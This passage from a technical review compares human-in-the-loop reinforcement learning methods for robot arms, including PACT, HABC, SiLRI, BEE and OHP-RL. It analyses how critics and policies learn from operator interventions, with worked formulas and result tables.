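However, the credit doesn't automatically pass back beyond the takeover state. At first the policy would still take the rejected action there, so the credit passes further back only if the critic scores this untried action highly, perhaps because it resembles the person's action or because both actions share a state. That high score is an error that needs repair. Once the policy has learned the correction, the credit passes back as it does in PVP and is partly deserved.

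Wang and Wang train their critic to predict the discounted reward that actually followed each stored action, so every mistake in a rescued episode gets credit for the later success, reduced only by discounting. The ReF-HIL paper points out that this can raise the value of the agent's own errors. Wang and Wang's policy imitates either its own current action or a stored one, whichever the critic scores higher, so it could copy one of these mistakes. The method still reached 99% on the USB task in half an hour, and a version that planned one action at a time reached 96% in an hour, so undeserved credit evidently doesn't have to ruin learning. Wang and Wang leave a comparison with a TD-trained critic to future work, so their results can't show whether the method would do better without the undeserved credit.

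### Finding the bad stretch

PACT's repair begins with a progress model, a small network that estimates how much of the task is complete. It is trained on 20 demonstrations before the robot starts practising. Its inputs are the changes in the camera images and in the arm's position since the start of the episode. Its target is the fraction of the demonstration completed, so step 30 of 100 has a target of 0.3. An extra term ties the last tenth of each demonstration to the discounted reward.

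After each successful episode that contains a takeover, PACT runs the model over the recording. The bad segment starts at a point before the takeover where estimated progress drops by more than 0.045 within four steps. The segment ends when progress has begun to rise three steps in a row. If that never happens, it ends on the step before the takeover.

Liu and colleagues checked the flagged segments against the arm's recorded path, which the rule doesn't use directly. The direction of motion differed from that of the nearest demonstration by an average of 64 to 83 degrees in flagged segments, depending on the task, and 39 to 55 degrees elsewhere. The flagged paths were also less direct, though the difference was negligible on the simplest task, pressing a toaster's lever (0.521 against 0.530, where 1 is a straight line).

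So the model tends to pick out worse movements, but we don't know how many it misses. The rule is triggered only when progress drops, and Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people also step in when progress levels off. A sideways lunge at the bell might not trigger it either, since it brings the arm closer to the goal. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the model can make errors on tasks with repeated or backward movements, and that these errors carry over into the critic.

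### Cutting the Bellman targets

PACT next asks whether the critic ranks the preference pair correctly at the takeover state s. With a⁺ for the corrective action and a⁻ for the policy's action, it computes the gap

A = max(Q(s, a⁻) − Q(s, a⁺), 0)

The gap is positive only when the critic scores the policy's action above the person's. PACT then subtracts a share of it from the target of every step t in the bad segment:

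y = r + γ Q(s′, π(s′)) − w(t) A, with w(t) = exp(−3 (t_end − t) / (t_end − t_start))

Suppose the critic scores the policy's action 0.70 and the person's 0.55, a gap of 0.15. At the end of the segment the weight is 1, so the target falls by the full 0.15. Halfway through it falls by 0.033, and at the start by 0.0075. Liu and colleagues made the weight rise this way because the early steps may have been harmless exploration, while the later ones are more closely connected to the takeover.

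The gap measures undeserved credit only indirectly. PACT repairs the bad segment only when the critic scores the policy's action above the person's at the takeover. If the critic gave the person's action 0.70 and the policy's 0.65, the gap would be zero, and the segment would keep all the credit it had received from the rescue. Even when PACT does repair the segment, it does not correct the ranking directly, because the rejected action still has no target of its own. That action's score falls only if the critic generalises from the lowered scores of similar actions a few steps earlier.

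The cuts also accumulate, so a step's score can fall by far more than the formula subtracts directly. Suppose the policy would still repeat the same moves throughout an 11-step segment. The first step's target falls by only 0.0075 directly, but it also depends on the next step's score, which has fallen too, as have the scores of the steps after it. If the gap stayed at 0.15, TD learning would eventually lower the first step's score by about 0.48. In practice, the gap should shrink as the scores fall, which limits the total drop. But the early steps' scores can still fall considerably, even though the weights are meant to keep their cuts small.

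ReF-HIL handles the same steps with a ranking instead of a cut. Luo and colleagues take up to ten of the agent's actions just before each intervention and train the critic to score them, on average, below the reference action for the same state. The reference action keeps its value, and the method doesn't need a progress model to find the segment. But it may penalize all ten actions even if only the last two were bad.

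### A policy loss that overshoots the correction

PACT also uses the preference pair in the policy's own loss. With a for the policy's average action, which always lies between −1 and 1, the added term is

(a − a⁺)² + 1 / ((a − a⁻)² + ε)

The first part pulls the policy towards the correction and the second pushes it away from the rejected action. A small constant ε keeps the fraction finite. The whole term is added to the usual critic-based loss with a weight of 0.2.

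A more familiar choice would be to raise the log-probability of the corrective action relative to the rejected one, as some preference methods for language models do. Liu and colleagues avoid this because the policy is a bell curve, squeezed to fit the range of actions, and its log-probabilities depend on the curve's width σ. Halfway between the two actions, measured before the squeezing, the gradient of the log-probability loss is

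|δ| / (2σ²)

where δ is the distance between them. For actions of 0.6 and 0, δ is 0.69. If σ shrinks from 0.5 to 0.05, the gradient grows from 1.4 to 139. Policies normally become less random as they learn, so the updates could become violent just as the arm was getting good at the task. PACT's loss uses only the average action, so σ drops out.

Liu and colleagues prove that the gradient of their loss never exceeds 4 + 4/ε² per action dimension. This bound is reassuring only if ε is fairly large. At ε = 0.01 it is about 40,000, and they don't list the value of ε they used.

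The repulsion term can also push the policy past the person's action. Suppose the person's action is 0.6, the rejected action is 0 and ε is negligible. If the policy copies the person exactly, the loss is 0 + 1/0.36 = 2.78. If it outputs 1, the limit of the range, the loss is only 0.16 + 1 = 1.16. Without that limit, the minimum would be at about 1.19.

At 0.6, the weighted term pushes the policy outwards with a strength of 1.85. To hold the policy there, the critic's score would have to fall at that rate as the action increased, which is steep for scores that mostly lie between 0 and 1. Smaller corrections make the problem worse, because with a negligible ε the minimum is always at least 1 away from the rejected action, or half the whole range, even if the operator only nudged the arm by 0.1. A larger ε reduces the effect but doesn't remove it. At ε = 1, the minimum for the same pair of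 actions is still about 0.88.

PVP's labels can also make a policy overshoot, but here the cause is the policy loss itself, whose minimum is not at the preferred action. A squared distance to the correction would have its minimum at the correction. Putting a preference directly into the policy's loss therefore doesn't guarantee that the policy will end up at the preferred action.

### PACT's results and its ablation

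Liu and colleagues compared PACT with HIL-SERL on five tasks with a real robot arm. Each cell in the table gives HIL-SERL's result first and PACT's second. The last column gives the critic's average error on the flagged segments, measured against the discounted reward that followed in the recorded episode.

| Task | Success (%) | Intervention rate (%) | Critic's error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pressing a toaster lever | 85.0 / 95.0 | 43.6 / 19.1 | +0.029 / −0.042 |
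| Inserting a block | 73.0 / 90.0 | 45.3 / 32.5 | +0.114 / −0.061 |
| Picking out a banana | 67.0 / 95.0 | 35.8 / 26.1 | +0.019 / −0.107 |
| Moving an eggplant to a plate | 55.0 / 70.0 | 54.9 / 36.6 | +0.054 / −0.146 |
| Moving a part between pegs | 10.0 / 62.5 | 56.0 / 47.2 | +0.060 / −0.152 |
| Average | 58.0 / 82.5 | 47.1 / 32.3 | +0.055 / −0.102 |

PACT did better than HIL-SERL on every task and needed less human help. Its training time averaged 63 minutes, compared with 81 for HIL-SERL. The gain on the hardest task is too large to dismiss, but the smaller gains are harder to judge because Liu and colleagues don't give the number of test trials or the variation between training runs.

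Relative to the recorded reward, HIL-SERL's critic scores the bad segments too high and PACT's scores them too low, with PACT's error the larger of the two on four of the five tasks. Some of PACT's underestimate may be correct, because the recorded reward includes the person's rescue. An agent acting alone from those states would presumably do worse, so a good critic should score them below the recorded reward, though nobody measured how far below.

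HIL-SERL's errors don't quite fit the diagnosis either. If the reward for the rescue had only been propagated back in full, the critic's scores would match the recorded reward and the error would be zero. The scores are higher than the recorded reward, so something else must be raising them. The critic may be overestimating, as critics often do, or its scores may reflect a current policy that would finish sooner than the recorded episode did. A better check would start the arm from states in the bad segments, let it continue without help, and compare its success with the critic's scores.

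Scores that are too low also cause problems. In the cable-routing task, Luo and colleagues took a successful run from late in training and scored its steps with critics saved at earlier stages. After about five minutes of training, the scores from ReF-HIL's critic differed from the recorded reward by 0.136 on average. Without the value estimates learned from human data, the difference was 0.648, mostly because the critic badly undervalued steps far from the goal. This finding is compatible with that of Liu and colleagues, who looked at bad steps rather than good ones. But on a long task, a method that only lowers targets could make the undervaluing worse.

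Of these studies, PACT's ablation comes closest to comparing critic-side and policy-side use of the same takeovers. Liu and colleagues removed each use in turn on the block-insertion task and tested the arm after 30 minutes of training.

| Version | Success (%) | Intervention rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Full PACT | 90 | 32.5 |
| Without the policy loss | 80 | 45.0 |
| Without the critic repair | 60 | 41.3 |

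Removing the critic repair lowered success by 30 points, while removing the policy loss lowered it by 10. This suggests that the critic repair contributes more to success, which counts against the simplest argument for training the policy directly. The policy loss seems to reduce the need for help slightly more than the critic repair does.

The ablation covers one task, apparently with one run per version. If each figure came from 20 trials, 80% and 60% would be 16 and 12 successes, a difference that chance could easily produce. The critic repair and the policy loss also use different information. The repair draws on the progress model and changes the targets for a whole stretch of steps, while the policy loss uses only the first moment of each takeover. The ablation therefore can't show whether the same comparison works better in the critic or in the policy. The policy loss it tests is also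 the one that overshoots, so a better-designed loss might have performed better alone.

The table has no row with both the policy loss and the critic repair removed. HIL-SERL's 73% on this task can't substitute for that row because it came after 52 minutes, not 30. Without the row, we can't tell whether the policy loss helps when the critic is left unrepaired. The policy loss could conceivably make the credit problem worse, since credit passes back more easily once the policy has learned the correction.

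### HABC: no outcome labels across a takeover

*Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (Fang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) introduces HABC, which prevents undeserved credit more simply, by limiting which steps are labeled with the episode's outcome. HABC is a method for improving vision-language-action models (VLAs), which are large pretrained networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Each episode is labeled a success or a failure. Every step gets that label unless someone intervened, in which case only the steps the policy took after the last intervention get it.

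If the policy performs poorly for 120 steps, a person steers for 60, and the policy then finishes the task in another 120, only the last 120 steps count as successful. The first 120 get no label, and the person's steps serve as demonstrations. Likewise, if the policy fails after a good correction, the correction doesn't count as a failure.

The labels train a network to estimate viability, the chance that the task will succeed from a given state. A second estimate, efficiency, predicts how many steps remain, and learns only from successful stretches, including the person's. The policy then imitates its own successful actions with the weight

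g = 1 + tanh((1 − p) A_v + p A_e)

where p is the estimated chance of success, A_v is the change in viability over the step (on a log-odds scale) and A_e is the progress made beyond what one step should bring. If success is 90% likely and a step achieves nothing, A_v is 0 and A_e is −1, so the weight drops from 1 to 0.28. The weights depend on the estimates for successive states, and the policy never follows a critic's slope.

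HABC needs no progress model and can't cut a target by too much, but it discards information. A takeover is fairly good evidence that something had gone wrong, yet HABC attaches no outcome label to the steps before it. RLIF penalises the last of those steps, and PACT may lower the scores of several. HABC loses the most information when the person completes the task, because the policy doesn't regain control and the episode provides no outcome labels. In Fang and colleagues' experiments, operators took over and completed the task in about half of the episodes that were failing.

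The viability estimate still seems to work on such episodes. In one recording of a robot filling a pencil pouch, the estimate fell sharply when the robot missed its grasp and rose again as the person restored the grasp, even though the person's steps had no outcome labels. The network had presumably learned from other episodes what a good grasp looks like.

Fang and colleagues tested HABC on three two-armed tasks with soft objects: putting a marker in a pouch and zipping it up, standing a paper bag upright and putting a bottle in it, and filling a drawstring bag with snacks. After training on 200 demonstrations per task, the pretrained model succeeded in 36%, 44% and 12% of trials. HABC raised these rates to 60%, 78% and 22% after three rounds of 100 practice episodes. The best versions from further rounds reached 92%, 88% and 38% in 50 trials each. Those later versions also applied the critic's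 weights to the person's actions, so that poor corrections counted for less.

These gains are large, but it is unknown how much of them comes from the rule about takeovers. HABC beat the baseline without the rule on all three tasks, but that baseline also used a single critic and discarded most of the practice data with a hard threshold. Fang and colleagues tested a version without the efficiency estimate, which finished each task more slowly. They did not test a version that labelled rescued episodes from start to finish and kept everything else the same.

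## SiLRI and BEE: holding the policy near the human where corrections are consistent

PACT and HABC both change what the agent learns from the steps around a takeover. SiLRI (December 2025) and BEE (September 2026) leave the critic's training unchanged and instead let the policy follow the critic only within a limited distance of what the person would have done. That distance is small where the person's corrections agree with one another and larger where they vary.

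### SiLRI's model of the operator

In *Real-world Reinforcement Learning from Suboptimal Interventions*, Zhao, Jin and colleagues (2025) recorded 20 demonstrations of a robot arm hanging a Chinese knot, a decorative knotted cord, on a small hook. The operator picked up the knot in much the same way each time but moved inconsistently wherever the task needed precision. The researchers concluded that the robot should copy the operator where their movements are consistent and rely on the critic elsewhere.

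SiLRI's critic learns from ordinary Bellman targets, with a reward of 10 for success and −0.05 for every other step. Half of each batch comes from demonstrations and human-controlled steps, as in HIL-SERL. What SiLRI adds is a model of the operator, a network that takes in a state and outputs a bell curve over actions with mean h(s) and spread σ(s). It trains on the demonstrations and on every step the person controls. The policy is close enough to the person when

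‖π(s) − h(s)‖² ≤ 6σ(s) + 0.1

The left side is the squared distance between the two actions, summed over six directions of movement and rotation. The right side is the tolerance, where σ(s) is the average spread over the same six directions and 0.1 is a little extra slack.

Each number in an action lies between −1 and 1. If the spread σ is 0.02, the policy can differ from the person by about 0.19 in every direction at once, and if σ is 0.5, by about 0.72. So when the spread grows 25-fold, the permitted distance grows less than fourfold. The appendix derives a stricter rule, in which the distance grows in proportion to the spread, but the loss used in training doesn't follow it.

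The spread also depends on how long the model trains. If it kept training on the same few corrections, σ could shrink to almost zero, and the operator would look certain in every state. To prevent this, Zhao, Jin and colleagues update the model only after 50 new human-controlled steps.

### A weight that adjusts to the critic

The policy minimises

[ −Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) ‖π(s) − h(s)‖² ] / (1 + λ(s))

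where λ(s) is the weight on imitation and comes from a network of its own. In states where the policy is outside the tolerance, training raises λ(s). Once the policy is inside, λ(s) falls towards zero and the critic has more say. Mathematically, λ(s) is a Lagrange multiplier, a standard device for optimising one quantity while keeping another within a limit. Dividing by 1 + λ(s) stops a large weight from causing violent updates and doesn't affect the balance between the two terms.

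If the action has one dimension and the critic's score rises with a constant slope of 1, the critic pushes the policy up with strength 1. Imitation pulls it back toward the human action with strength 2λ times the distance between them. The two cancel at a distance of 1/(2λ). With λ = 0.5, the policy settles 1.0 away from the human action, which is half the full range. With λ = 5, it settles 0.1 away.

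A steeper slope needs a larger λ. Since λ(s) rises until the policy is back inside the tolerance, SiLRI can in principle find the right weight for each state without anyone measuring the slope. But λ adjusts slowly, because its network has a learning rate 100 times lower than the others to keep training stable. On a cabinet-opening task, λ averaged more than 1 early in training and later settled at around 0.3.

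### Eight tasks on two robot arms

Zhao, Jin and colleagues tested SiLRI on eight tasks, including opening a cabinet, folding a rag and inserting a USB plug. Training took 40 to 65 minutes per task, and an episode counted as a success only if nobody intervened. SiLRI reached 90% success in at most half the time HIL-SERL needed, or about 18 minutes sooner. On the cabinet task, this took SiLRI 15 minutes and HIL-SERL roughly 35.

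On the Chinese knot, SiLRI reached a stable 100% success rate after an hour. HG-DAgger, which only imitates the operator, fell to 40% as the operator's poorer corrections accumulated. After training, the researchers ran 15 trials per method on four of the tasks, then repeated them while moving the object at an awkward moment. The table gives success rates in percent, first without and then with this disturbance. ConRFT fine-tunes a VLA with reinforcement learning and an imitation loss of fixed weight.

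| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ConRFT | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closing a bin | 93 / 7 | 93 / 33 | 100 / 47 | 100 / 93 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 53 / 27 | 27 / 20 | 47 / 27 | 67 / 47 |
| Hanging the knot | 53 / 27 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 0 | 100 / 53 |
| Picking up a spoon | 87 / 27 | 47 / 27 | 87 / 60 | 87 / 80 |

SiLRI's performance dropped on the knot mainly because the gripper failed to close. SiLRI trains the gripper only by imitation, without the critic.

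HIL-SERL was at a disadvantage here because objects moved by up to 30 cm along each axis, compared with less than 10 cm in earlier work, and the arm could rotate freely. That leaves a lot of space to explore, and imitation helps most when exploration is hard. HG-DAgger even led all the reinforcement learning methods for the first ten minutes. But SiLRI also beat HIL-SERL when a rival group, Mo and colleagues, ran both. SiLRI pressed the bell in 100% of trials, compared with 98% for HIL-SERL, pushed a ball to its target in 46%, compared with 36%, and moved a sandbag in 66%, compared with 16%.

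To study the quality of corrections, Zhao, Jin and colleagues had a skilled and an unskilled operator each train the arm to push the T-shaped block. The skilled operator took an average of 99 steps to finish the task by hand, and the unskilled one took 125. Over the last ten minutes of an hour's training, SiLRI's success rate stayed around 74%. HG-DAgger averaged 63% at the end, with a confidence band that dropped as low as 40%, though the band doesn't mean much with one run per operator. The comparison also leaves out HIL-SERL, so any method with a critic might have been just as steady.

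The ablation used the bin-closing task. Without the imitation term, the arm took about 13 minutes longer to reach a similar success rate. Without the critic, it had some success after about 10 minutes but couldn't sustain it. With λ fixed at 0.5, the arm could close the bin by itself after 10 minutes, then got worse as more poor corrections came in. ReF-HIL had reported similar damage from adding a permanent pull towards a reference action.

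These results support combining imitation with a critic and letting the weight change, but they don't test SiLRI's central idea, which is to set the tolerance in each state according to the operator's variability. Testing that would require a version with a learned λ(s) but the same tolerance in every state. Without it, we can't tell whether a reasonable fixed tolerance would have done as well.

### What variation in human actions can mean

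Roboticists have long used the consistency of demonstrations to decide how precisely a robot should follow them. In *Geometry-aware Manipulability Learning, Tracking and Transfer* (2018), a robot followed a demonstrated profile of arm postures closely where the demonstrations agreed and loosely where they varied. The demonstrations agreed most at the start and end of the task, so the robot could save effort in between.

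This assumes that people's corrections vary when precision doesn't matter. On the Chinese knot, they varied because the task required precision that people couldn't achieve. A loose tolerance makes sense in both cases. Relying on the critic does little harm when precision doesn't matter, but when the person is struggling with a delicate movement, a small error by the critic ruins the attempt, so SiLRI needs a good critic by then.

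Human corrections can also vary because a task has several good solutions. Suppose an operator steers around an obstacle at −0.6 half the time and at 0.6 the other half. The fitted bell curve then has its mean at 0, which would steer straight into the obstacle. Its spread of 0.6 at least makes the tolerance wide enough for the policy to pass on either side, whereas a fixed imitation loss would keep pulling the policy towards the middle.

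Consistency doesn't guarantee quality either. Teegavarapu and colleagues compared about 40,000 human-controlled steps with what the fully trained policy would have done in the same states. Their reference critic scored the policy's actions at least as high as the person's, although both succeeded about 70% to 80% of the time. Here too, they attributed the gap to people following a different plan. An operator who always grasps from the left is consistent, so SiLRI would hold the policy tightly to that grasp even if the policy had found a better one from the right. Q-OIL limits this risk by keeping its pull towards the corrections weak in every state.

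### RLT: storing the correction as a proposal

BEE applies SiLRI's idea to robots that already know roughly what to do. It builds on RLT, a method from the company Physical Intelligence, which Xu, Springenberg and colleagues (2026), in *RL Token*, describe in detail. RLT starts from a VLA and freezes it. The VLA proposes a short sequence of actions, and a small policy, which also receives a compressed summary of the VLA's internal features, edits the proposal before the robot acts. The small policy minimises

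−Q(s, a) + w ‖a − ã‖²

where a is the edited sequence, ã is the VLA's proposal and w is a fixed weight. The second term keeps the edits modest. To stop the policy from simply copying its input, Xu and colleagues blank out the proposal in half of the training samples, though the second term still pulls towards it.

When a person takes over during training, RLT overwrites the stored proposal with the human action. Zhao, Yan and colleagues (2026) object in *BEE* that this trains the policy on an input it will never get in use. Suppose the VLA proposes −0.2 and the operator corrects it to 0.4. RLT stores 0.4 as the proposal. In half of the updates, the policy sees 0.4 and learns to output 0.4, which it can do by copying. When the robot works alone, the VLA proposes −0.2 in the same state, and a policy that has learned to copy will repeat that mistake.

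The blanked samples reduce this problem because in them the policy must predict the human action from the state alone. But the deployed policy always receives the VLA's proposal, and the stored corrections contain no examples of how to respond to a bad one, so only the critic can train it to depart from −0.2.

The objection is sound, but RLT's results don't show how much the substitution hurts. RLT raised success on the hardest part of a screw-driving task from 20% to 65%. Physical Intelligence's *Precise Manipulation with Efficient Online RL* (2026) reports that, after 15 minutes of robot data, RLT plugged in an Ethernet cable in a median of 66 steps, compared with 146 for human operators. Human takeovers were optional, and Xu and colleagues don't report a version without them. They did train a policy that never sees a proposal, so the mismatch can't affect it. That policy eventually matched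 full RLT on the Ethernet task, but it learned more slowly and failed more often during training.

### BEE: a different tolerance in each direction

BEE stores the VLA's proposal and the human action side by side. A correction model, trained only on human-corrected samples, takes in the state and the proposal. It predicts the difference between the proposal and what the person would do, and how much that difference varies in each action dimension. Adding the predicted difference to the proposal gives a predicted human action h. The constraint is

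(1/D) Σᵢ (aᵢ − hᵢ)² / σᵢ² ≤ 0.3

where D is the number of values in the action sequence and σᵢ is the predicted spread in dimension i. As in SiLRI, a learned λ(s) enforces the constraint, and the critic learns from ordinary Bellman targets. The correction model is only needed in training. Afterwards the robot runs on the frozen VLA and the small policy that edits its proposals.

SiLRI averages the operator's spread over all directions, so an erratic direction loosens the limit on the consistent ones. Suppose an operator is consistent in five directions, with a spread of 0.15, and erratic in the sixth, with a spread of 0.6. The erratic direction raises SiLRI's permitted distance from 1.0 to 1.2, and the policy can use all of that distance in a direction where the operator was consistent. BEE addresses this by dividing the squared error in each direction by σᵢ², the square of the spread in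 that direction. An error of 0.3 then counts as 4 in a consistent direction and 0.25 in the erratic one. BEE still limits only the average over all directions, so no single direction has a hard limit.

Zhao, Yan and colleagues checked this premise on a task in which a two-armed robot plugs in a phone charger. The spread of people's corrections varied by a factor of about three across the seven joints of the arm they corrected, and the model's predictions followed the same pattern. On interventions the model hadn't trained on, its prediction of the human action was closer in every joint to the real action than the VLA's proposal was.

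### BEE's results

The researchers tested BEE on three real tasks and one simulated task. The table gives success rates in percent, with the intervention rate during training in brackets.

| Task | VLA alone | RLT | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0 | 58.3 (22.5) | 100.0 (12.2) |
| Hanging up a snack packet | 0.0 | 21.7 (62.1) | 85.0 (17.0) |
| Aligning a cloth with a frame | 36.7 | 73.3 (85.3) | 90.0 (65.3) |
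| Placing a bowl (simulated) | 28.3 | 76.7 (26.2) | 90.0 (27.4) |
| Average | 38.8 | 57.5 (49.0) | 91.2 (30.5) |

The average gap, 91.2% against 57.5%, is large, and the gap on the snack packet is too large to be explained by chance in the 60 test trials. But each method seems to have been trained only once per task, so the figures don't show how much results vary between training runs. On the charger and the cloth, success was measured only on the final, precise part of the task.

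RLT's code isn't public, so Zhao, Yan and colleagues wrote their own version. They gave both methods 20 episodes of human corrections and then 70 episodes of practice on each real task, or 25 on the simulated one. Xu and colleagues had trained RLT for 400 to 1,000 episodes. With about three times as much practice data, RLT reached 96.7% on the charger, close to BEE's 100%. The comparison shows that BEE learns faster from few corrections, but it is weaker evidence of how well RLT would eventually perform.

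SiLRI and HIL-SERL both scored 0% on the snack packet and the bowl, with the operator in control for more than 90% of training. These scores are very weak evidence about SiLRI's single tolerance, because both methods had to learn their policies from scratch within the same small budget, while BEE started from a VLA already trained on 200 to 900 demonstrations of each task.

BEE's ablations are more useful. One version measured distance the same way in every dimension, with a similar overall tightness. It did as well as BEE on the charger but much worse on the snack packet, so treating the dimensions separately can matter a lot. However, the published measurements of human consistency all come from the charger task, where separate treatment made no difference to success. Nobody has shown that people's corrections of the snack-hanging movement are more consistent in some dimensions than in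 others.

Two other versions changed the correction model. Replacing it with direct imitation of the raw corrections lowered success on the snack packet. Keeping it but removing the VLA's proposal from its input lowered success even further, because the VLA's proposals are partly random. Suppose the operator's action is always 0.6, while the VLA proposes anything from 0 to 0.4. The difference then ranges from 0.2 to 0.6, so a model without the proposal as input will treat the operator as inconsistent.

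But this problem arises only because BEE predicts differences. For a model that predicts the human action, as SiLRI's does, the target would be 0.6 every time. The ablation shows that BEE's correction model needs the proposal, but not that SiLRI's kind of model would do worse. The researchers also didn't test RLT's substitution in BEE, so their criticism of it rests on reasoning about design, not on an experiment. The two methods also differ in the constraint, which may explain most of the gap.

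### Imitation or preference?

SiLRI and BEE learn from the action the person took, but not from the person's rejection of another action. They can fairly be described as imitation rather than preference learning. Zhao, Jin and colleagues draw a similar distinction, placing SiLRI among methods that use the human's action rather than those that treat an intervention as a preference signal.

Their instructions to operators also fit that description. The operator performs the whole task for the first three to five episodes. The first time the robot goes badly wrong after that, the operator lets it run until time is up. If the robot makes the same serious mistake twice, the operator steps in earlier the next time, and after five failures in a row, the operator performs the whole task again. Much of the data therefore consists of complete demonstrations, and the operator deliberately leaves many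 mistakes uncorrected.

The objection to the loss function is weaker than it may seem. The squared distance from the human action is zero for the corrective action and positive for the rejected one, so it always ranks the pair correctly.

SiLRI loses the information that a particular alternative wasn't good enough. Suppose the policy proposes 0.3 in one direction, the person does 0.6, and their actions match in the other five. The squared distance is 0.09, which is less than the fixed slack of 0.1. Even if the person makes this correction every time, SiLRI treats the rejected action as close enough, and λ(s) falls towards zero. If the rejected movement was the sideways drift that tips the bell over, the difference of 0.3 may determine whether the bell falls. A loss that compared the two actions would keep favouring 0.6.

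BEE comes closer to keeping the rejected action, because it stores the VLA's proposal. But the person overrode the small policy's edited version of that proposal, and BEE doesn't use the edited version as a rejected action. BEE's loss has no term that pushes the policy away from either one and, like RLT's, includes a term that pulls it towards the VLA's proposal. With the settings for the charger task, λ has to exceed 3.2 before the pull towards the predicted human action is the stronger of the two, even in the dimensions where the model allows the least spread.

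*GAINS* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), by ten researchers who had all worked on SiLRI, uses the timing of human takeovers, which SiLRI had left out. It drops the imitation loss and, like RLIF, gives the step before each takeover a reward of −1. The researchers first measured how reliable that timing is. Two operators watched 100 videos of failing robots five times each and marked when they would step in. For both operators, more than half of the marks differed by over a third of a second between viewings, and for one of them, 13% differed by more than 3.3 seconds.

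In GAINS, Zhang and colleagues handle this by having the critic learn a range of possible returns for each action, and the robot picks actions whose bad outcomes are least bad. GAINS passed 90% success on two real tasks within 35 to 60 minutes. But it penalises an action the robot had already carried out, so it doesn't use the rejected proposal either. They also didn't compare it with SiLRI, so it is unclear whether the timing of a takeover is more useful than the movement that follows.

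Relying on the operator's movements works less well when people correct the robot only roughly. When Mo and colleagues had operators steer the arm to a safe area rather than back towards the desired path, SiLRI's success rate with the sandbag fell from 66% to 30%.

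## OHP-RL: a preference loss on the policy

SiLRI's loss contains only the action the person took. OHP-RL, which Mo and colleagues published in May 2026, adds the rejected action to the policy's loss. They assume that a person who takes over is often expressing a relative judgment rather than prescribing an exact movement. For example, an operator who steers the arm back above the bell is ruling out a sideways push, and many slightly different corrections would have served the same purpose.

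### Where the preference enters

OHP-RL mostly works like HIL-SERL, with the same two replay buffers and batches drawn half from each, but it also stores the rejected actions. The critic learns only from executed actions and the task reward, without PVP's labels. The policy follows the critic's gradient, with soft actor-critic's usual entropy bonus.

OHP-RL then adds a preference loss to the policy's update. For each preference pair, the loss is

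β(s) [ ‖π(s) − a⁺‖ − ‖π(s) − a⁻‖ ]

The first distance is from the policy's action to the corrective action a⁺, and the second is to the rejected action a⁻. Neither is squared. A separate network, the gate, produces the weight β(s), which sets how strongly the preference counts in each state.

### The shape of the loss

In the earlier example, the agent proposes 0 and the person does 0.6. If the policy outputs 0, the bracket is 0.6 − 0 = 0.6. It falls to 0 at 0.3 and to −0.6 at 0.6, with a constant slope of −2. Outside this range, both distances change at the same rate, so the bracket stays at 0.6 below 0 and at −0.6 above 0.6. In one dimension, the loss therefore has a nonzero slope only between the two actions.

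The loss is also bounded, because the triangle inequality implies that the two distances differ by at most the distance between a⁺ and a⁻. For actions with six components between −1 and 1, that is at most about 4.9. The gradient with respect to the policy's action never exceeds 2β in magnitude, whereas the gradient of the repulsion term in Liu and colleagues' PACT can be thousands of times larger near the rejected action if the term's constant ε is small.

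PACT's loss can drive the policy past the correction. OHP-RL's loss is the same at 0.6, 0.8 and 1, so the critic determines which of them the policy chooses. If the critic's slope points back towards 0 and is smaller than 2β, the policy stops at 0.6. The policy can therefore keep improving in the direction of a correction it has already learned. This is an advantage over a permanent squared pull, which halved success in ReF-HIL's cable-routing test.

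The flat stretch below 0 is a drawback. If the critic moves the policy from 0 to −0.2, the policy is further from the correction, but the old pair no longer pushes it back. A squared-distance loss would pull harder at −0.2 than anywhere between there and the correction. Because training is online, the person will probably take over again at −0.2, creating a new pair that pushes the policy toward the correction. Randomness in the policy also weakens the push. If its sampled actions scatter narrowly and evenly around 0, half of them fall where the loss is flat, so the average slope is −1 instead of −2.

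Because the distances aren't squared, the strength of the push doesn't depend on the size of the correction. In SiLRI, a consistent correction from 0.3 to 0.6 can have no effect, since the difference falls within the fixed slack. OHP-RL keeps pushing with a strength of 2β until the policy reaches 0.6. It pushes just as hard when the two actions differ by only 0.02, which may be just a tremor in the operator's hand, but it stops once the policy has moved by 0.02.

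Because the robot's actions have several dimensions, the loss is completely flat only on the straight line through the rejected action and the correction, outside the segment between them. Away from that line, the loss can push the policy's action in an odd direction. For example, if the policy's action lies 0.1 behind the rejected action and 0.1 to one side, the loss pushes it forward with a strength of 0.28β and further sideways with a strength of 0.57β, because getting away from the rejected action lowers the loss faster than approaching the correction does.

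### The critic's hold on the gate

The gate is where the critic comes back in. OHP-RL trains β(s) towards

σ( Q(s, a⁺) − Q(s, π(s)) )

where σ is the logistic function and π(s) is the policy's current action. If the critic scores the two actions equally, the target is 0.5. It rises when the critic prefers the human action and falls when the critic prefers the policy's.

With a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise, the critic's scores should lie roughly between 0 and 1, so their difference lies between −1 and 1 and the target between about 0.27 and 0.73. The range is approximate because the entropy bonus also affects the scores. The target would reach either end only if the critic predicted almost immediate success from one action and failure from the other. A more ordinary difference of 0.15 gives a target of 0.54. Once the policy has learned a correction, its action is nearly the same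 as the person's, and the target returns to 0.5. Mo and colleagues do report an average gate value close to 0.5.

So how much can the critic really interfere? If OHP-RL simply adds the two losses, moving the policy from 0 to 0.6 lowers the preference loss by 1.2β. Suppose the critic scores the rejected action higher than the correction by some amount g. The same move then raises the critic-based part of the loss by g, while the gate falls to σ(−g). The correction still comes out ahead as long as g is below about 0.46, nearly half the range of possible scores. For a correction of only 0.1, the limit is about 0.1. The critic can therefore outweigh small corrections fairly easily, but large ones only when it disagrees strongly with the person. (This compares the two end points. A dip in the critic's scores between them could still stop the policy on the way.)

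OHP-RL is therefore a fairly direct method, but its gate gives a correction the most weight where the critic already scores it above the policy's action. In those states, the policy would often have learned the correction from the critic anyway. Where the critic scores the policy's action higher, the gate reduces the person's influence. This is sensible if the correction was clumsy, as many were in the study by Teegavarapu and colleagues, but if the critic is wrong, the gate weakens the correction where it would be most useful. The score gap alone doesn't show whether the correction or the critic is at fault. The gate's narrow range limits the damage in both directions, since even a correction that the critic gives a very low score keeps more than half its usual weight.

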